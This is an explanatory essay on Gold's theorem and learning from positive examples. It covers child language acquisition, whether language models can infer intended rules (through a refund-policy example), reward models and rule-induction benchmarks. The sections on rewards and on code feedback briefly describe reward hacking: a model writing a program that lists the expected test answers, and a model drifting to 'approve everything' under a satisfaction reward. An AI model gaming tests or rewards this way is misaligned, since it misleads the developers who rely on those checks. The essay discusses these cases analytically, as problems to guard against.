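Memory matters much more for breadth. Suppose the class contains the positive integers, the even numbers and the odd numbers, and the target is the positive integers. When a memoryless learner sees 8, the target might be the even numbers, so the learner can output only even numbers. After an odd example, it can output only odd numbers, so it never covers more than half of the target. The problem is worse in larger classes, and Kleinberg and colleagues found that for infinite classes, covering any positive share of the target is impossible in general.

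For a finite class, a learner can do better if it chooses which examples to remember. With five languages, Kleinberg and colleagues' results guarantee that the learner's output reaches the following shares of the target infinitely often.

| Examples stored | Share guaranteed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | All |

Each stored example rules out at least one language, which makes the remaining problem easier. But remembering the most recent examples does not improve the guarantee, however many the learner keeps, because the adversary can put so many uninformative examples between the useful ones that the learner never has two useful ones in memory at once.

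Kleinberg and colleagues also considered learners that try to identify the target language and remember only their latest guess. For some classes of just three languages, no such learner succeeds, although a learner with full memory can identify any finite class. If the final guess may differ from the target on finitely many strings, a learner that remembers only its latest guess can succeed on any finite class.

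The learner orders the languages so that smaller ones come first, ignoring finite differences. It keeps its guess while the examples fit and moves to the next language when an example doesn't. If the guess lacks infinitely many members of the target, one of them will eventually appear and make the learner move on. Because of the order, the learner also reaches the target before any language with infinitely many extra strings.

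*Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) measures a learner's memory in bits and considers the languages that a finite automaton with at most s states can recognise. Only finitely many such languages exist over a fixed alphabet, so a learner with enough memory can identify any of them.

Flammarion and colleagues describe a learner whose memory grows only polynomially with the number of states, s, and the size of the alphabet. It eventually outputs an automaton that accepts only members of the target and includes every member longer than 2s − 2 letters. With ten states and a two-letter alphabet, it may miss members among the 524,287 strings of up to 18 letters, but it accepts all longer members. They also proved that missing far fewer strings requires memory that grows exponentially with s, which is enough to identify the target exactly.

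The learner has to be given the limit s in advance. Without a limit, the targets include all the regular languages, and no learner is guaranteed to miss only finitely many strings, however much memory it has.

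## What the theorem shows about children learning a language

Many linguists believe that children, like the learner that Flammarion and colleagues describe, start with a limit on the languages they consider. Gold's theorem became one of the best-known arguments for this view. In Johnson's reconstruction, the argument has four premises:

1. If nothing restricts the languages that children consider, then natural languages are unlearnable without negative examples.
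2. Children get no negative examples.
3. Natural languages are learnable, because children learn them.
4. Any restriction on the languages that children consider must be innate.

If all four premises are true, children are born with restrictions on the languages they can learn. Gold's theorem is supposed to establish the first premise, since an unrestricted class contains every finite language and many infinite ones. The conclusion favours rationalists, who think that much of what we know about language is innate. Empiricists think that children learn to speak with the same general abilities they use to learn other things, such as that dogs like meat.

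Gold himself concluded more cautiously in 1967 that if identification in the limit is the right model, at least one of three things must be true. The class of human languages may be much smaller than the grammars of the time suggested, children may receive negative examples that nobody has recognised, or something may restrict the texts children hear.

Steven Pinker in 1989 and Martin Nowak and colleagues in 2001 used the theorem to draw conclusions about children's need for negative examples. Cowie and Prinz objected to the argument's second premise on the grounds that children have indirect negative evidence. They also doubted that the restrictions must be innate. Gold's theorem cannot settle whether the restrictions are innate, because his model does not represent where they come from.

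A restriction can also be innate without being specific to language. If a brain can store only grammars up to a certain size, then only finitely many grammars are possible, and a learner can identify any finite class of languages from positive examples. A general limit on memory would therefore be enough to avoid Gold's negative result, although the number of possible grammars would still be enormous.

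Linguists often make a simpler argument, called the *logical problem of language acquisition*. A child learning English might guess a language that contains every English sentence and also "Kicked Mary the boy". No English sentence would contradict this guess, so something else must prevent the child from making it or keeping it. Johnson points out that indirect negative evidence could solve this problem, because a child who never hears such sentences could retreat to a smaller language. Gold's theorem is harder to answer this way, because any rule about when to retreat fails on some text. In 2004, Brian MacWhinney listed several other ways for children to avoid or correct such errors, including cautious generalisation, learning word by word, and competition between forms.

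### Whether adults correct children

In an influential 1970 study, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found that parents' approval depended mainly on whether a child's statement was true, not whether it was grammatical. Later researchers looked for subtler reactions, such as repeating or rephrasing a child's sentence, and found that some were more common after errors.

Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, called this "noisy feedback" and asked whether a child could use it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that parents rephrase 20 per cent of ungrammatical sentences and 12 per cent of grammatical ones. Rephrasing is then only weak evidence of an error, and a child would have to say the same bad sentence about 90 times, on average, to bring the odds of an error to 10 to 1. Marcus calculated from the published data that a child would need more than 85 repetitions to be reasonably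 certain. He also argued that no type of feedback reaches all children, at all ages, for all kinds of error. He concluded that children must have internal means of unlearning their mistakes.

Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark reached a different conclusion in 2003. They studied recordings of five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French, and counted how often adults reformulated what a child had said, as when a child says "he goed home" and a parent asks "he went home?" Adults reformulated errors significantly more often than they repeated error-free sentences, and did so at similar rates for errors of pronunciation, word form, vocabulary and syntax. The children often took up the adult's wording or acknowledged it, and they sometimes rejected a reformulation that got their meaning wrong.

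A reformulation is more informative than the reactions in Marcus's calculation, because it shows the child which part of the sentence to change. But Chouinard and Clark measured children's immediate responses, so their study does not establish that reformulations cause children to eventually stop making the errors. Flammarion and colleagues cite both studies and call the claim that children learn only from positive examples "now-contentious".

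If parents reacted reliably to every error, a child who tried out sentences would be like Gold's learner that asks whether strings belong to the target language. Since learning any one language requires only finitely many negative examples, even occasional correction could be enough in principle, provided it was reliable and covered the sentences on which the child's guess and the target differ.

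### Two meanings of "learnable"

Johnson's main objection is that "learnable" means one thing in Gold's theorem and another when we say that children learn languages. He calls Gold's notion *identifiability* and the everyday one *acquirability*. This objection does not depend on whether parents correct children.

| | Identifiable | Acquirable |
|---|---|---|
| Who must succeed | At least one possible learner | Almost every normal child |
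| On which examples | Every text for the target | Almost any normal experience of the language |
| How soon | After any finite time | Between about one and five years of age |
| How accurately | Exactly | Closely enough |

A class of languages can be identifiable without being acquirable by children, or the reverse. The class of all finite languages is identifiable, but it includes languages of a trillion unrelated sentences, which no child could memorise by the age of five. Johnson cites an estimate that children acquire their language after hearing about 4.3 million sentences. Conversely, children could acquire a class even if some very strange texts would defeat every learner, as long as they never encounter those texts.

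The argument therefore fails on either reading. If "learnable" means identifiable, Gold's theorem supports the first premise, but we have no reason to believe the third, because children's success with normal speech does not show that a learner could succeed on every text. If "learnable" means acquirable, the third premise is plainly true, but Gold's theorem does not support the first.

Johnson compares this to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic. Calculator makers don't have to worry about this, because the truths a calculator misses are far from anything their customers want to calculate. Johnson thinks the texts on which learners fail are similarly far from anything children hear.

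This comparison is an analogy, and Johnson does not prove that ordinary speech is free of troublesome texts. He doesn't need to, because anyone who applies the theorem to real children must show that the limit it describes matters for them.

### The reply from limited time and data

Defenders of innate restrictions can accept Johnson's distinction and argue that real acquisition is harder than identification. Johnson himself notes that very few classes are identifiable by a fixed deadline. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) make a more general reply, arguing that every mathematical model of learning has to trade off the range of possible targets, the kinds of data, and the time and computation available. Their case does not depend on Gold's theorem, because the theorem is only one example of this trade-off.

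Kodner and colleagues argue that Chater and Vitányi's learner, which can predict any computable source, is not a counterexample, because it has to succeed only on data from computable sources and is not itself computable. They know of no method for learning all computable languages that works with a realistic amount of time and data. Even Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin, who are sympathetic to empiricism, recommend studying restricted classes of grammars that can be learned efficiently.

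Children learn a language in only a few years from a limited sample, and a learner that considers every possible grammar would usually need far more time and data. But the deadline proof still uses texts that an adversary chooses, and a real child may hear more helpful sentences. Steven Piantadosi (2024) adds in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that a large set of hypotheses does not always require much data, since each bit of information can halve the number of likely hypotheses. He cites his own work with Yuan Yang, in which a program searched a huge space of algorithms and learned key grammatical computations from tiny samples.

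The two sides also disagree about what counts as a restriction. Kodner and colleagues regard any built-in bias that makes learning feasible as a form of *universal grammar*, Noam Chomsky's term for the innate principles behind all human languages. Piantadosi agrees that every learner has biases, but asks whether they are specific to language and resemble the principles that Chomsky's followers proposed. A general preference for simple patterns would meet the mathematical requirement for a restriction without supporting those principles.

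### Language models as evidence

In a paper first circulated in 2023, Piantadosi argues that language models learn grammar even though their designers built in none of the principles that Chomsky's followers considered necessary. He connects this to Gold's theorem, saying that linguists claimed to have a proof that learning in an unrestricted space was impossible, and that "it turned out to be wrong".

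Gold's proof is correct, and no model's success could refute it. The theorem allows a learner to succeed on any single target language and on every text that anybody actually writes, so a model that has learned English from ordinary writing is not a counterexample. Such a model could still undermine the first premise in Johnson's everyday sense, by showing that a learner without innate grammar can acquire a language well enough from normal input.

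According to the philosopher Gabe Dupre's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2026), such a demonstration requires a model with no better data than a child has and no hidden biases towards human grammar. The model should also learn the rules that people use, because two systems can produce the same sentences in different ways.

Large models fail the first requirement. Kodner and colleagues estimate that children hear at most about ten million words a year, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion words and parts of words. At that rate, a child would need about 30,000 years to hear as much. Piantadosi accepts that models get at least a few thousand times more data than children, but suspects that they need most of it to learn about meaning and the world. He cites Zhang and colleagues, whose models learned most grammatical features from 10 to 100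 million words.

Hidden biases are harder to rule out. Kodner and colleagues describe an experiment in which Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni trained networks on a few examples that fitted two rules, one based on nested structure and one on linear order. Nobody had programmed in a bias towards either rule, but transformers, the type of network behind most language models, apparently learned the nested one, while some other networks learned the linear one.

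Researchers have also tested models on "impossible" languages, whose rules no known human language follows. Chomsky's supporters argue that a system that learns these as easily as English cannot explain why human languages have the form they do. Julie Kallini and colleagues found in 2024 that models learned English more easily than altered versions of it, such as one with reversed word order. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) replies that models learn several other impossible languages well, including partially reversed ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a preference for human languages supports Piantadosi's side only if it comes from general constraints on learning, because a preference specific to language is the kind of bias the models were supposed to do without.

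### Models trained on a child's share of words

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, trained small models on 10 to 50 million words, roughly what children hear by the age of five. Most of the material was transcribed speech. They tested four kinds of rule that linguists believe children learn from too little evidence:

- **Questions.** "The man who did read the book will leave" becomes "Will the man who did read the book leave?" The speaker moves "will", although "did" comes first.
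- **Islands.** English speakers reject "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", because a question word cannot refer to a gap inside the phrase "after seeing".
- **Reflexives.** In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the last word must refer to the girl, so "himself" would be wrong.
- **"Wanna".** "Who do you want to laugh?" is acceptable, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not.

Yang and colleagues removed from the training data the sentences that directly demonstrate these rules. They then gave the models pairs of sentences and counted how often each model gave the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The last column shows the results for a simple model that predicts each word from the four before it.

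| Rule | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million words | Simple model, 50 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.7% | 53.8% | 56.9% |
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 61.4% |
| Reflexives | 52.8% | 65.1% | 43.1% |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 74.6% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn something about all four rules without direct examples, since every transformer score in the table is significantly above chance. But the result for questions is weak evidence, because the simple model, which doesn't represent sentence structure, did slightly better than the transformer. Kodner and colleagues had warned that models can pass such tests by exploiting accidental word patterns. The results for reflexives are more convincing, because the transformer improved with more data while the simple model stayed below chance.

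Direct examples made no consistent difference. Even with 100 million words and the direct examples, the transformer scored only 51.9 per cent on questions, the most famous of the four cases. Children follow this rule between about three and five years old. Yang and colleagues caution that tests of children and models are too different for an exact comparison, but conclude that children learn most of these rules from less data.

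They also tried to close this gap by giving transformers biases based on theories of human learning. One model first trained on sequences of matching brackets, another received guidance from the grammatical structure of each sentence, and a third began with a poor memory for distant words. These changes improved performance on broad tests of grammar but did not consistently help with the four rules.

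## The argument that language models cannot infer intended rules from examples

People often convey a rule to a language model by giving it examples. A shop might show a model some refund claims that its staff approved and then ask it to decide the next one. The intended rule is the one the staff have in mind. An argument based on Gold's theorem concludes that no model is certain to find it:

1. The rules that people might intend form a rich class, such as a superfinite one.
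2. Demonstrations show only behaviour that the intended rule allows.
3. A language model working from demonstrations is a learner in Gold's sense, and no such learner can identify every rule in such a class from such examples.
4. Therefore no language model is guaranteed to settle on the intended rule.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction from several related claims. The closest is Karbasi and colleagues' proof that, for most classes, a detector that sees only correct statements cannot learn to recognise a generator's errors. Their proof concerns the set of true statements, however, rather than a rule that somebody intends. The blog post *Three limits on understanding language* applies Gold's theorem to text in general. It argues that no amount of text could show a learner whether a new sentence is valid English unless the learner already shares some information with the processes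 that produced English.

The conclusion in step 4 is weaker than the claim that language models cannot infer intended rules. Under Gold's theorem, a learner can still get any particular rule right on every text, so the theorem does not imply that a model will get the shop's rule wrong.

### Twenty approved refunds

Suppose the staff approve twenty claims, all for less than $50 and all made within 30 days of purchase. They intend both limits to apply. At least five rules fit these approvals, and the table shows how three further decisions would affect each rule.

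| Rule | Refused: $80 on day 10 | Refused: $20 on day 45 | Approved: $30 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | Fits | Ruled out | Fits |
| Within 30 days | Ruled out | Fits | Fits |
| Both limits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Approve everything | Ruled out | Ruled out | Fits |
| Exactly these twenty claims | Fits | Fits | Ruled out |

No approved claim can refute "approve everything", because that rule allows every claim. The two refusals rule out all the general rules except the one the staff intend, and one new approval rules out the list of twenty. A refused $80 claim on day 45 would have been much less useful, because it breaks both limits and so refutes only "approve everything".

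With only these five candidates, however, approvals alone would eventually be enough to identify the rule. *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) notes that Gold showed that every finite class is identifiable. Here the learner can always guess the smallest rule that fits the approved claims. It starts with the list and moves to "both limits" when an approved claim is not on the list. If an approved claim breaks one limit, the learner drops that limit.

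Gold's theorem applies if there are infinitely many possible claims and the rule might be to approve all of them or only those on some finite list, because these rules form a superfinite class. The theorem's general form also applies to more natural rules. Suppose refunds must be within 30 days, and the shop may have a price limit of any whole number of dollars, or no limit at all. The rules with a price limit form a growing chain, and the rule with no limit is their union, so no learner can identify every rule in this class from approvals.

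### Is the class of intended rules rich enough?

The chain of price limits is endless only if prices have no maximum. If the shop's most expensive item costs $2,000, higher limits make no difference, and a learner can identify the rule by guessing the lowest limit that fits. Many other everyday rules also allow only a finite number of cases. If a claim consists only of an amount in cents and a number of days from 0 to 30, 154,969 possible claims meet both of the shop's limits. A claim that includes the customer's explanation could in principle be any length, but every language model has a maximum input length.

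The rules may also be limited in length. As with programs, any known limit makes the class finite, so the first premise, taken literally, is false. If every rule had to fit on a page of 3,000 characters, using a set of 100 different characters, there would be about 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible pages.

This hardly helps the shop. Even with a finite class, a learner may have to wait for a claim that arrives once in a century, and it may make many wrong decisions before then. Since making the class finite removes Gold's obstacle but hardly changes the practical problem, most of that problem must have another source.

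Some papers also overestimate how many classes the theorem covers. Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their result with the class containing the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, and so on, and state that it has no detector. But the number k is a tell-tale for the multiples of k, so by their own theorem a detector exists. *Three limits on understanding language* likewise says that the guessing game has no winning strategy for infinite languages, although a learner can win it on the multiples by taking the greatest common divisor of the examples.

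### Do demonstrations show only what is allowed?

The second premise depends on how the person conveys the rule. There are three common ways:

| Method | What the model receives | Evidence of what the rule forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Examples and instructions in the text it reads before answering | Whatever the person includes |
| Training on demonstrations | Good answers, which training makes more probable | Any refusals among them, and the absence of other answers |
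| Training with rewards | A score for each answer the model tries | Low scores |

Even a set of good demonstrations can contain negative examples. If the shop's records show how a careful employee handled every claim, each correct refusal is an example of good behaviour and also shows that the rule does not allow that claim to be paid. Like a function, the rule gives one output for each input, so seeing the right decision rules out the other. The premise that the learner sees no negative examples holds for the refund rule only if somebody has removed the refusals from the records.

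The premise is more plausible for tasks with many acceptable answers. An employee's polite reply to a customer doesn't show which other replies would have been rude. But such tasks are also easier for the model, because it needs to write only one acceptable reply, and a learner can produce valid examples without identifying the rule behind them. The refund task is harder because refusing a valid claim is also a mistake. The model has to distinguish valid claims from invalid ones, at least among the claims that customers actually make.

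The person can also state part of the rule in the prompt. "Refuse anything of $50 or more" excludes infinitely many claims at once, which no list of examples can do. An instruction helps only a learner that already understands the language, which models learn in earlier training. The instruction may still be ambiguous, for instance about whether the $50 includes postage.

When training on demonstrations makes one answer more probable, it must make others less probable, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. This could act as negative evidence, depending on which answers lose probability. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) describes training the language model Mistral-7B on up to 6,615 school science questions with their correct answers. Text unrelated to the question became less likely, but plausible wrong answers did not become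 much less likely. To answer correctly, a model must give the right answer a higher probability than the plausible wrong ones, such as "a fruit" over "a leaf" when the question is what a flower can become.

Hamdan and Yuret then trained a second version of the model on wrong answers. For each test question, they chose the option that the first version favoured most strongly relative to the second. The original model answered 60 per cent of the test questions correctly. Training on correct answers raised this to 66 per cent, and using both versions raised it to 81 per cent. Much of the gain came early. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 percentage points, whereas doubling the number of correct answers added less than one on average.

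Plausible wrong answers helped most, but even irrelevant answers taken from a different test raised accuracy to 70 per cent. Hamdan and Yuret infer that a few hundred wrong answers cannot have taught the model much science, so it must already have contained most of the knowledge it needed. Similarly, a few refused refunds might help a model choose between rules that it already rates as plausible. But this method can only score given options and is hard to use for writing answers, so the gains may differ in ordinary training.

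### Rewards and the rule behind them

In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers and receives a score, called a reward, for each. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) contrasts this with showing the model good answers, because the feedback is about what the model itself did. If the model approves an $80 claim and gets a low score, it has a negative example. It is in much the same position as Gold's learner that asks whether a string belongs to the target, so the second premise is false.

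The scores, however, rarely come directly from the person who has the rule in mind. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent. Developers therefore usually collect a limited number and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers use its scores to train the language model. But the reward model also has to generalise from a finite set of examples, and a comparison shows only which of two answers is better, when both may break the rule.

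Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers cannot in practice translate their intentions perfectly into a formal objective. They add that errors in approximation, estimation and optimisation would keep training from satisfying even a perfect objective exactly. If the shop rewards its model according to customer satisfaction, the rule "approve everything" may earn the highest reward, and further scores of this kind would only make the model more likely to follow it. Negative feedback helps a learner identify the rule that determines the feedback, which may not be the intended rule.

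### Does anyone choose the examples to mislead?

Shop staff have no reason to choose examples the way Gold's adversary does. Karbasi and colleagues say their negative result also holds for randomly generated data. But Angluin's work on sampling shows that random examples can make more classes learnable if the learner knows enough about the examples' probabilities.

Suppose the twenty refunds are a random sample of approved claims, and half of all claims are for $50 or more, regardless of how late they arrive. If "within 30 days" were the whole rule, the chance of all twenty being for less than $50 would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The absence of claims for $50 or more is therefore very strong evidence of a price limit.

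The evidence for a time limit may be much weaker. If only 5 per cent of claims arrive after 30 days, there is a 36 per cent chance that all twenty examples would arrive within 30 days even without a time limit, so the sample favours a time limit by less than 3 to 1. If the staff picked simple, typical cases by hand, the absence of expensive or late claims may mean very little. Staff can leave the same gap in the evidence as Gold's adversary would, even if they are not hostile.

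### A finite sample always fits many rules

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the fact that any finite sample fits many different rules, which can be shown without Gold's theorem. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) gives a simple proof for programs that answer yes or no. For any finite set of inputs and any way of labelling them, two programs can store the labels in the same table, but one answers "no" to every other input and the other answers "yes". So even if the shop shows both approvals and refusals, the examples alone cannot determine what to do with a new claim.

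| | Underdetermination | Gold's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | After any finite number of examples | Even if the examples never end |
| Which classes it affects | Any class in which two rules agree on the sample | Classes in which some rule has no tell-tale |
| Do negative examples remove it? | No, although they reduce the number of rules that fit | Yes, for an unrestricted learner and a class whose rules can be listed |

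A model that decides a claim after reading twenty approved refunds must act on a finite sample, which more than one rule can fit. Gold's theorem implies that more examples of the same kind may never settle which rule was intended, so collecting millions more approvals may not correct the model's errors.

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) uses underdetermination to argue that finite testing cannot certify that an AI system is acceptable on every possible input. In her example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above some threshold. The system is acceptable if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same outputs at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, so those nine tests cannot distinguish the acceptable system from the unacceptable one. Any testing method that never passes an unacceptable system must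 then reject both.

In this example, a tester who knows where the boundary lies can do much better with a single test at 0.05 than with nine tests elsewhere. That test separates every acceptable system from every unacceptable one, except that a system with a threshold of exactly 0.05 fails even though it is acceptable. For more complicated systems, there may be nobody who knows where to test, and Agarwal's general argument assumes that any finite set of tests will miss some important difference. But a person who knows the rule can choose examples close to its boundary.

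### Why feedback on code is different

Zhao uses Gold's framework to explain why language models have learned to write programs so successfully, while reinforcement learning has progressed less evenly on other tasks. He attributes the difference to the kind of feedback each task provides, and distinguishes five kinds.

| Feedback | What the learner can find out | Zhao's examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing that separates the rival hypotheses | The halting problem |
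| Adversarial | Something useful, but the target changes in response | Gaming a ranking algorithm |
| Noisy | A good approximation, given enough data | Spam detection |
| Indirect | Evidence from one side only, which never confirms a correct guess | Formal language learning, program testing |
| Direct | Whether each output is correct, immediately | Type checking, formal proof |

A model trained on existing programs gets only valid examples, which are indirect feedback. But programming tools also give direct feedback. A *compiler*, which translates a program into machine instructions, rejects invalid programs and often identifies the line and the kind of error. A model's developers can also run the programs it writes and see what happens. By contrast, no tool can point to the exact place where an essay becomes unconvincing.

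Zhao argues that even for code, a reward that records only whether a program passed its tests gives the model very little information. This single bit doesn't show where the program went wrong or why. A model can also earn the reward by writing a program that lists the expected answers to the tests. That program is the equivalent of "exactly these twenty claims", and the existing tests can't detect it.

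Reinforcement learning has nevertheless made models much better at programming and mathematics. Zhao replies that these models were first trained extensively on existing text and code, and that their rewards came from compilers, tests and other checks. Some developers also use reward models that score each step, which provides some of the detail that a single score leaves out.

Zhao's account of Gold's theorem contains three relevant mistakes. He writes that wrong hypotheses are eventually falsified with indirect feedback, but this is not true of guesses that are too large, such as "approve everything". He also writes that positive examples cannot distinguish two languages when one contains the other, but a learner can do so by guessing the smaller one first. Finally, he says that some superfinite classes permit generation in the limit, but his definition of generation requires every language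 to be infinite, and superfinite classes contain finite languages.

He also classifies tests inconsistently. The feedback table lists program testing as indirect feedback, but elsewhere he counts test suites as direct feedback. The table is more accurate, because tests can reveal an error but cannot confirm that a program is right on every input. Compilers give immediate and definite feedback, but a refund program that approves everything would still compile.

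Zhao recognises the wider problem that a developer who replaces a goal with something easier to measure cannot learn from the measurements alone how far the measure differs from the goal. His paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but it makes the testable prediction that, if models and amounts of data are comparable, performance should improve more predictably as models grow on tasks with more direct feedback.

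### What preferences learned from human text can do

The theorem's defenders are right that approved examples alone cannot guarantee that a model finds the intended rule. A second shop might have a $50 limit but no time limit, and its first twenty approved claims might be the same as the first shop's. A model given only these claims cannot tell the shops apart, so any rule it infers will be wrong for at least one of them, regardless of the model's size or how much text it was trained on.

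Others reply that training helps a model choose among the rules that fit. The model has been trained on a great deal of human writing, including shops' refund policies, and has learned what kinds of rule people use. A policy that combines a price limit and a time limit is much more familiar than a list of exactly twenty claims. If the model favors similar kinds of rule to the staff, it will usually find their rule from a few examples. *Three limits on understanding language* accepts this much, saying that the theoretical limits do not strictly apply to models that receive any "help" from their training or data.

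These positions are compatible, because one is about a guarantee for every rule in a class and the other is about the rules people usually intend. But the same preference that leads the model to the first shop's rule leads it away from the second shop's. Preferences learned from human text are therefore least reliable when someone wants something unusual and gives examples that look ordinary. The next section describes experiments on how often this happens.

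### Choosing better examples

A person who can state the rule should state it and use examples to settle what the wording leaves unclear. An approved claim for $49.99 and a refused one for $50 show where the price limit lies. Claims made on days 30 and 31 do the same for the time limit.

A refused case is most useful when it breaks only one condition. Suppose a rule has ten conditions that must all hold. There are 1,023 looser rules that require only some or none of these conditions. Ten refused cases, each breaking a different condition and meeting the other nine, are enough to rule out all 1,023. A thousand refused cases that each break several conditions may still leave some of the looser rules standing.

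Approvals, by contrast, show which conditions the rule does not have. If all twenty approved claims happened to arrive in the morning, another approved claim from the afternoon would show that the time of day doesn't matter. Varying everything irrelevant to the rule helps, and so does telling the model how the examples were chosen, because missing cases are much stronger evidence in a complete record of last month's decisions than in a handful of typical ones.

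The person can also ask the model for two rules that fit the examples and a case on which they differ. The model then resembles the learners that Charikar and colleagues study, which keep a short list of guesses, except that here someone can choose between them. If the two rules are "under $50" and "both limits", the person can choose by answering one question about a $20 claim on day 45.

Some cases will still be unlike any of the examples. *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, a post about AI alignment, suggests keeping a system away from such cases by comparing its behaviour with a "natural" distribution. A shop could do a simple version of this by letting the model decide ordinary claims and sending a $5,000 claim to staff.

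Zhao recommends giving the model feedback that identifies the decision at fault and the kind of failure, such as "refused because it was late" rather than "wrong". He also advises using a checker independent of the model, since a model that judges its own answers may repeat its mistakes. For programs, developers can keep some tests hidden from the model during training. A program that merely lists the answers to the visible tests will probably fail the hidden ones.

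## How well language models infer rules in experiments

Researchers have tested language models on many kinds of hidden rule, including Python functions, rules for rewriting strings, rules behind coloured-grid puzzles, and categories. They show the model some examples, then check whether it can state the rule or give the right answers on new cases.

As the section on children explained, no model's success can contradict Gold's theorem. A low score does not confirm the theorem either. A model whose rule contradicts the examples has made an ordinary mistake. Its failure resembles the one in Gold's proof only if the wrong rule fits the given examples as well as the right one does, and even then a few more examples might eliminate the wrong rule.

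### Rules for rewriting strings

Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *InductionBench*, tested models on some of the simplest functions from strings to strings. Each function changes or deletes letters depending on a few neighboring letters. For example, a rule might turn *a* into *b* whenever it comes after *b*. The functions fall into three classes. In the first, the change depends on the input letters, so *baa* becomes *bba*. In the second, it depends on the output letters to the left, so *baa* becomes *bbb*. In the third, it depends on the output letters to the right.

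Gold's obstacle doesn't arise here, because each example pairs an input with its only correct output, and a fast algorithm can recover any of these functions from a known sample of pairs. Hua and colleagues gave the models at least that sample and told them the class of functions, the alphabet and the window size (the number of neighbouring letters that can matter, counting the letter itself).

One of the harder settings used a four-letter alphabet, a window of four and three rules per function. In this setting, the basic sample for the first class covers all 340 strings of one to four letters, and the models saw twice that many pairs. The table gives the results for ten functions in that class.

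| Model | True rules found | Stated rules that were true | Functions for which the stated rules fitted every example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 10.0% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 10.0% | 3.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 2.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.3% | 2.5% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 36.7% | 22.1% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 73.3% | 59.6% | 10% |

The last column shows that these failures have little to do with Gold's theorem. As Hua and colleagues point out, a model could fit every example by listing each one as a separate rule. Only o3-mini fitted all the examples, and it did so for just one function in ten. Almost all the models' answers contradicted the data, so the models were not choosing the wrong rule from several that fitted.

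The models' rules fitted the sample less often as it grew, and almost never did when it was four or five times the basic size. Repeating the same pairs, which also makes the prompt longer, reduced their success much less. Gold's learners have unlimited memory, so larger samples don't cause them this problem.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their scores depend heavily on how much weight each setting gets in the average. On a larger set of 1,080 functions, o3-mini's rules fitted all the examples 5.7 per cent of the time when the hardest settings dominated the average, and 33.9 per cent of the time when the weighting was more even.

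### Writing a program from inputs and outputs

Wei, Suresh and colleagues' *CodeARC* (2025) uses a far richer class of 1,114 Python functions from existing collections of programming problems. The model starts with ten input-output pairs and can run the hidden function on inputs of its choice until it has seen 30 pairs. It can also make up to two submissions of a program. After each one, testing tools search for inputs on which the program and the hidden function differ, and the model is shown any they find.

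The model succeeds if the tools find no difference between its program's answers and the intended program's answers on new inputs, even if the code differs. Some wrong programs may pass, because no tool can determine in general whether two programs always agree.

Of the 18 models, o3-mini scored highest, at 52.7 per cent, and Llama-3.2-3B lowest, at 4.8 per cent. When the models were also given the function's original name, such as `is_palindrome`, o3-mini's score rose to 59.5 per cent. A name contains information about the programmer's intention that ten examples may not.

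o3-mini's first program reproduced all ten initial pairs for 67.6 per cent of the problems, but passed the testing tools for only 38.9 per cent. More than two in five of the programs that fitted the examples were therefore wrong.

More input-output pairs can remove this underdetermination. In a separate comparison, o3-mini's success rate rose from 51.3 per cent with 10 pairs to 56.1 per cent with 30. More chances to submit a program also helped. According to *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015), a learner that can submit guesses and receive counterexamples is as powerful in the limit as one that is given labelled examples.

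A model can recover a program without recovering what its author intended. In one run, the model's program fitted all the examples but failed the test because the hidden function crashes on certain kinds of data and the program did not. The model then wrote a version that matched the hidden function. The original programmer may never have thought about such data, but under this test the crash is part of the rule.

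### Rapid progress on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares and the grid each one turns into. The model has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public with no special training solved each puzzle.

In May 2025, the best model scored 3.0 per cent. By the end of that year, ARC Prize (2025) had verified a score of 37.6 per cent, at $2.20 per puzzle. The 2026 scores in the table come from ARC Prize's results page.

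| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

Between May 2025 and November 2026, the models became much better at finding the transformation each puzzle's designer had in mind, even though infinitely many transformations still fit the example grids. The 3.0 per cent result was therefore not a sign of Gold's limit.

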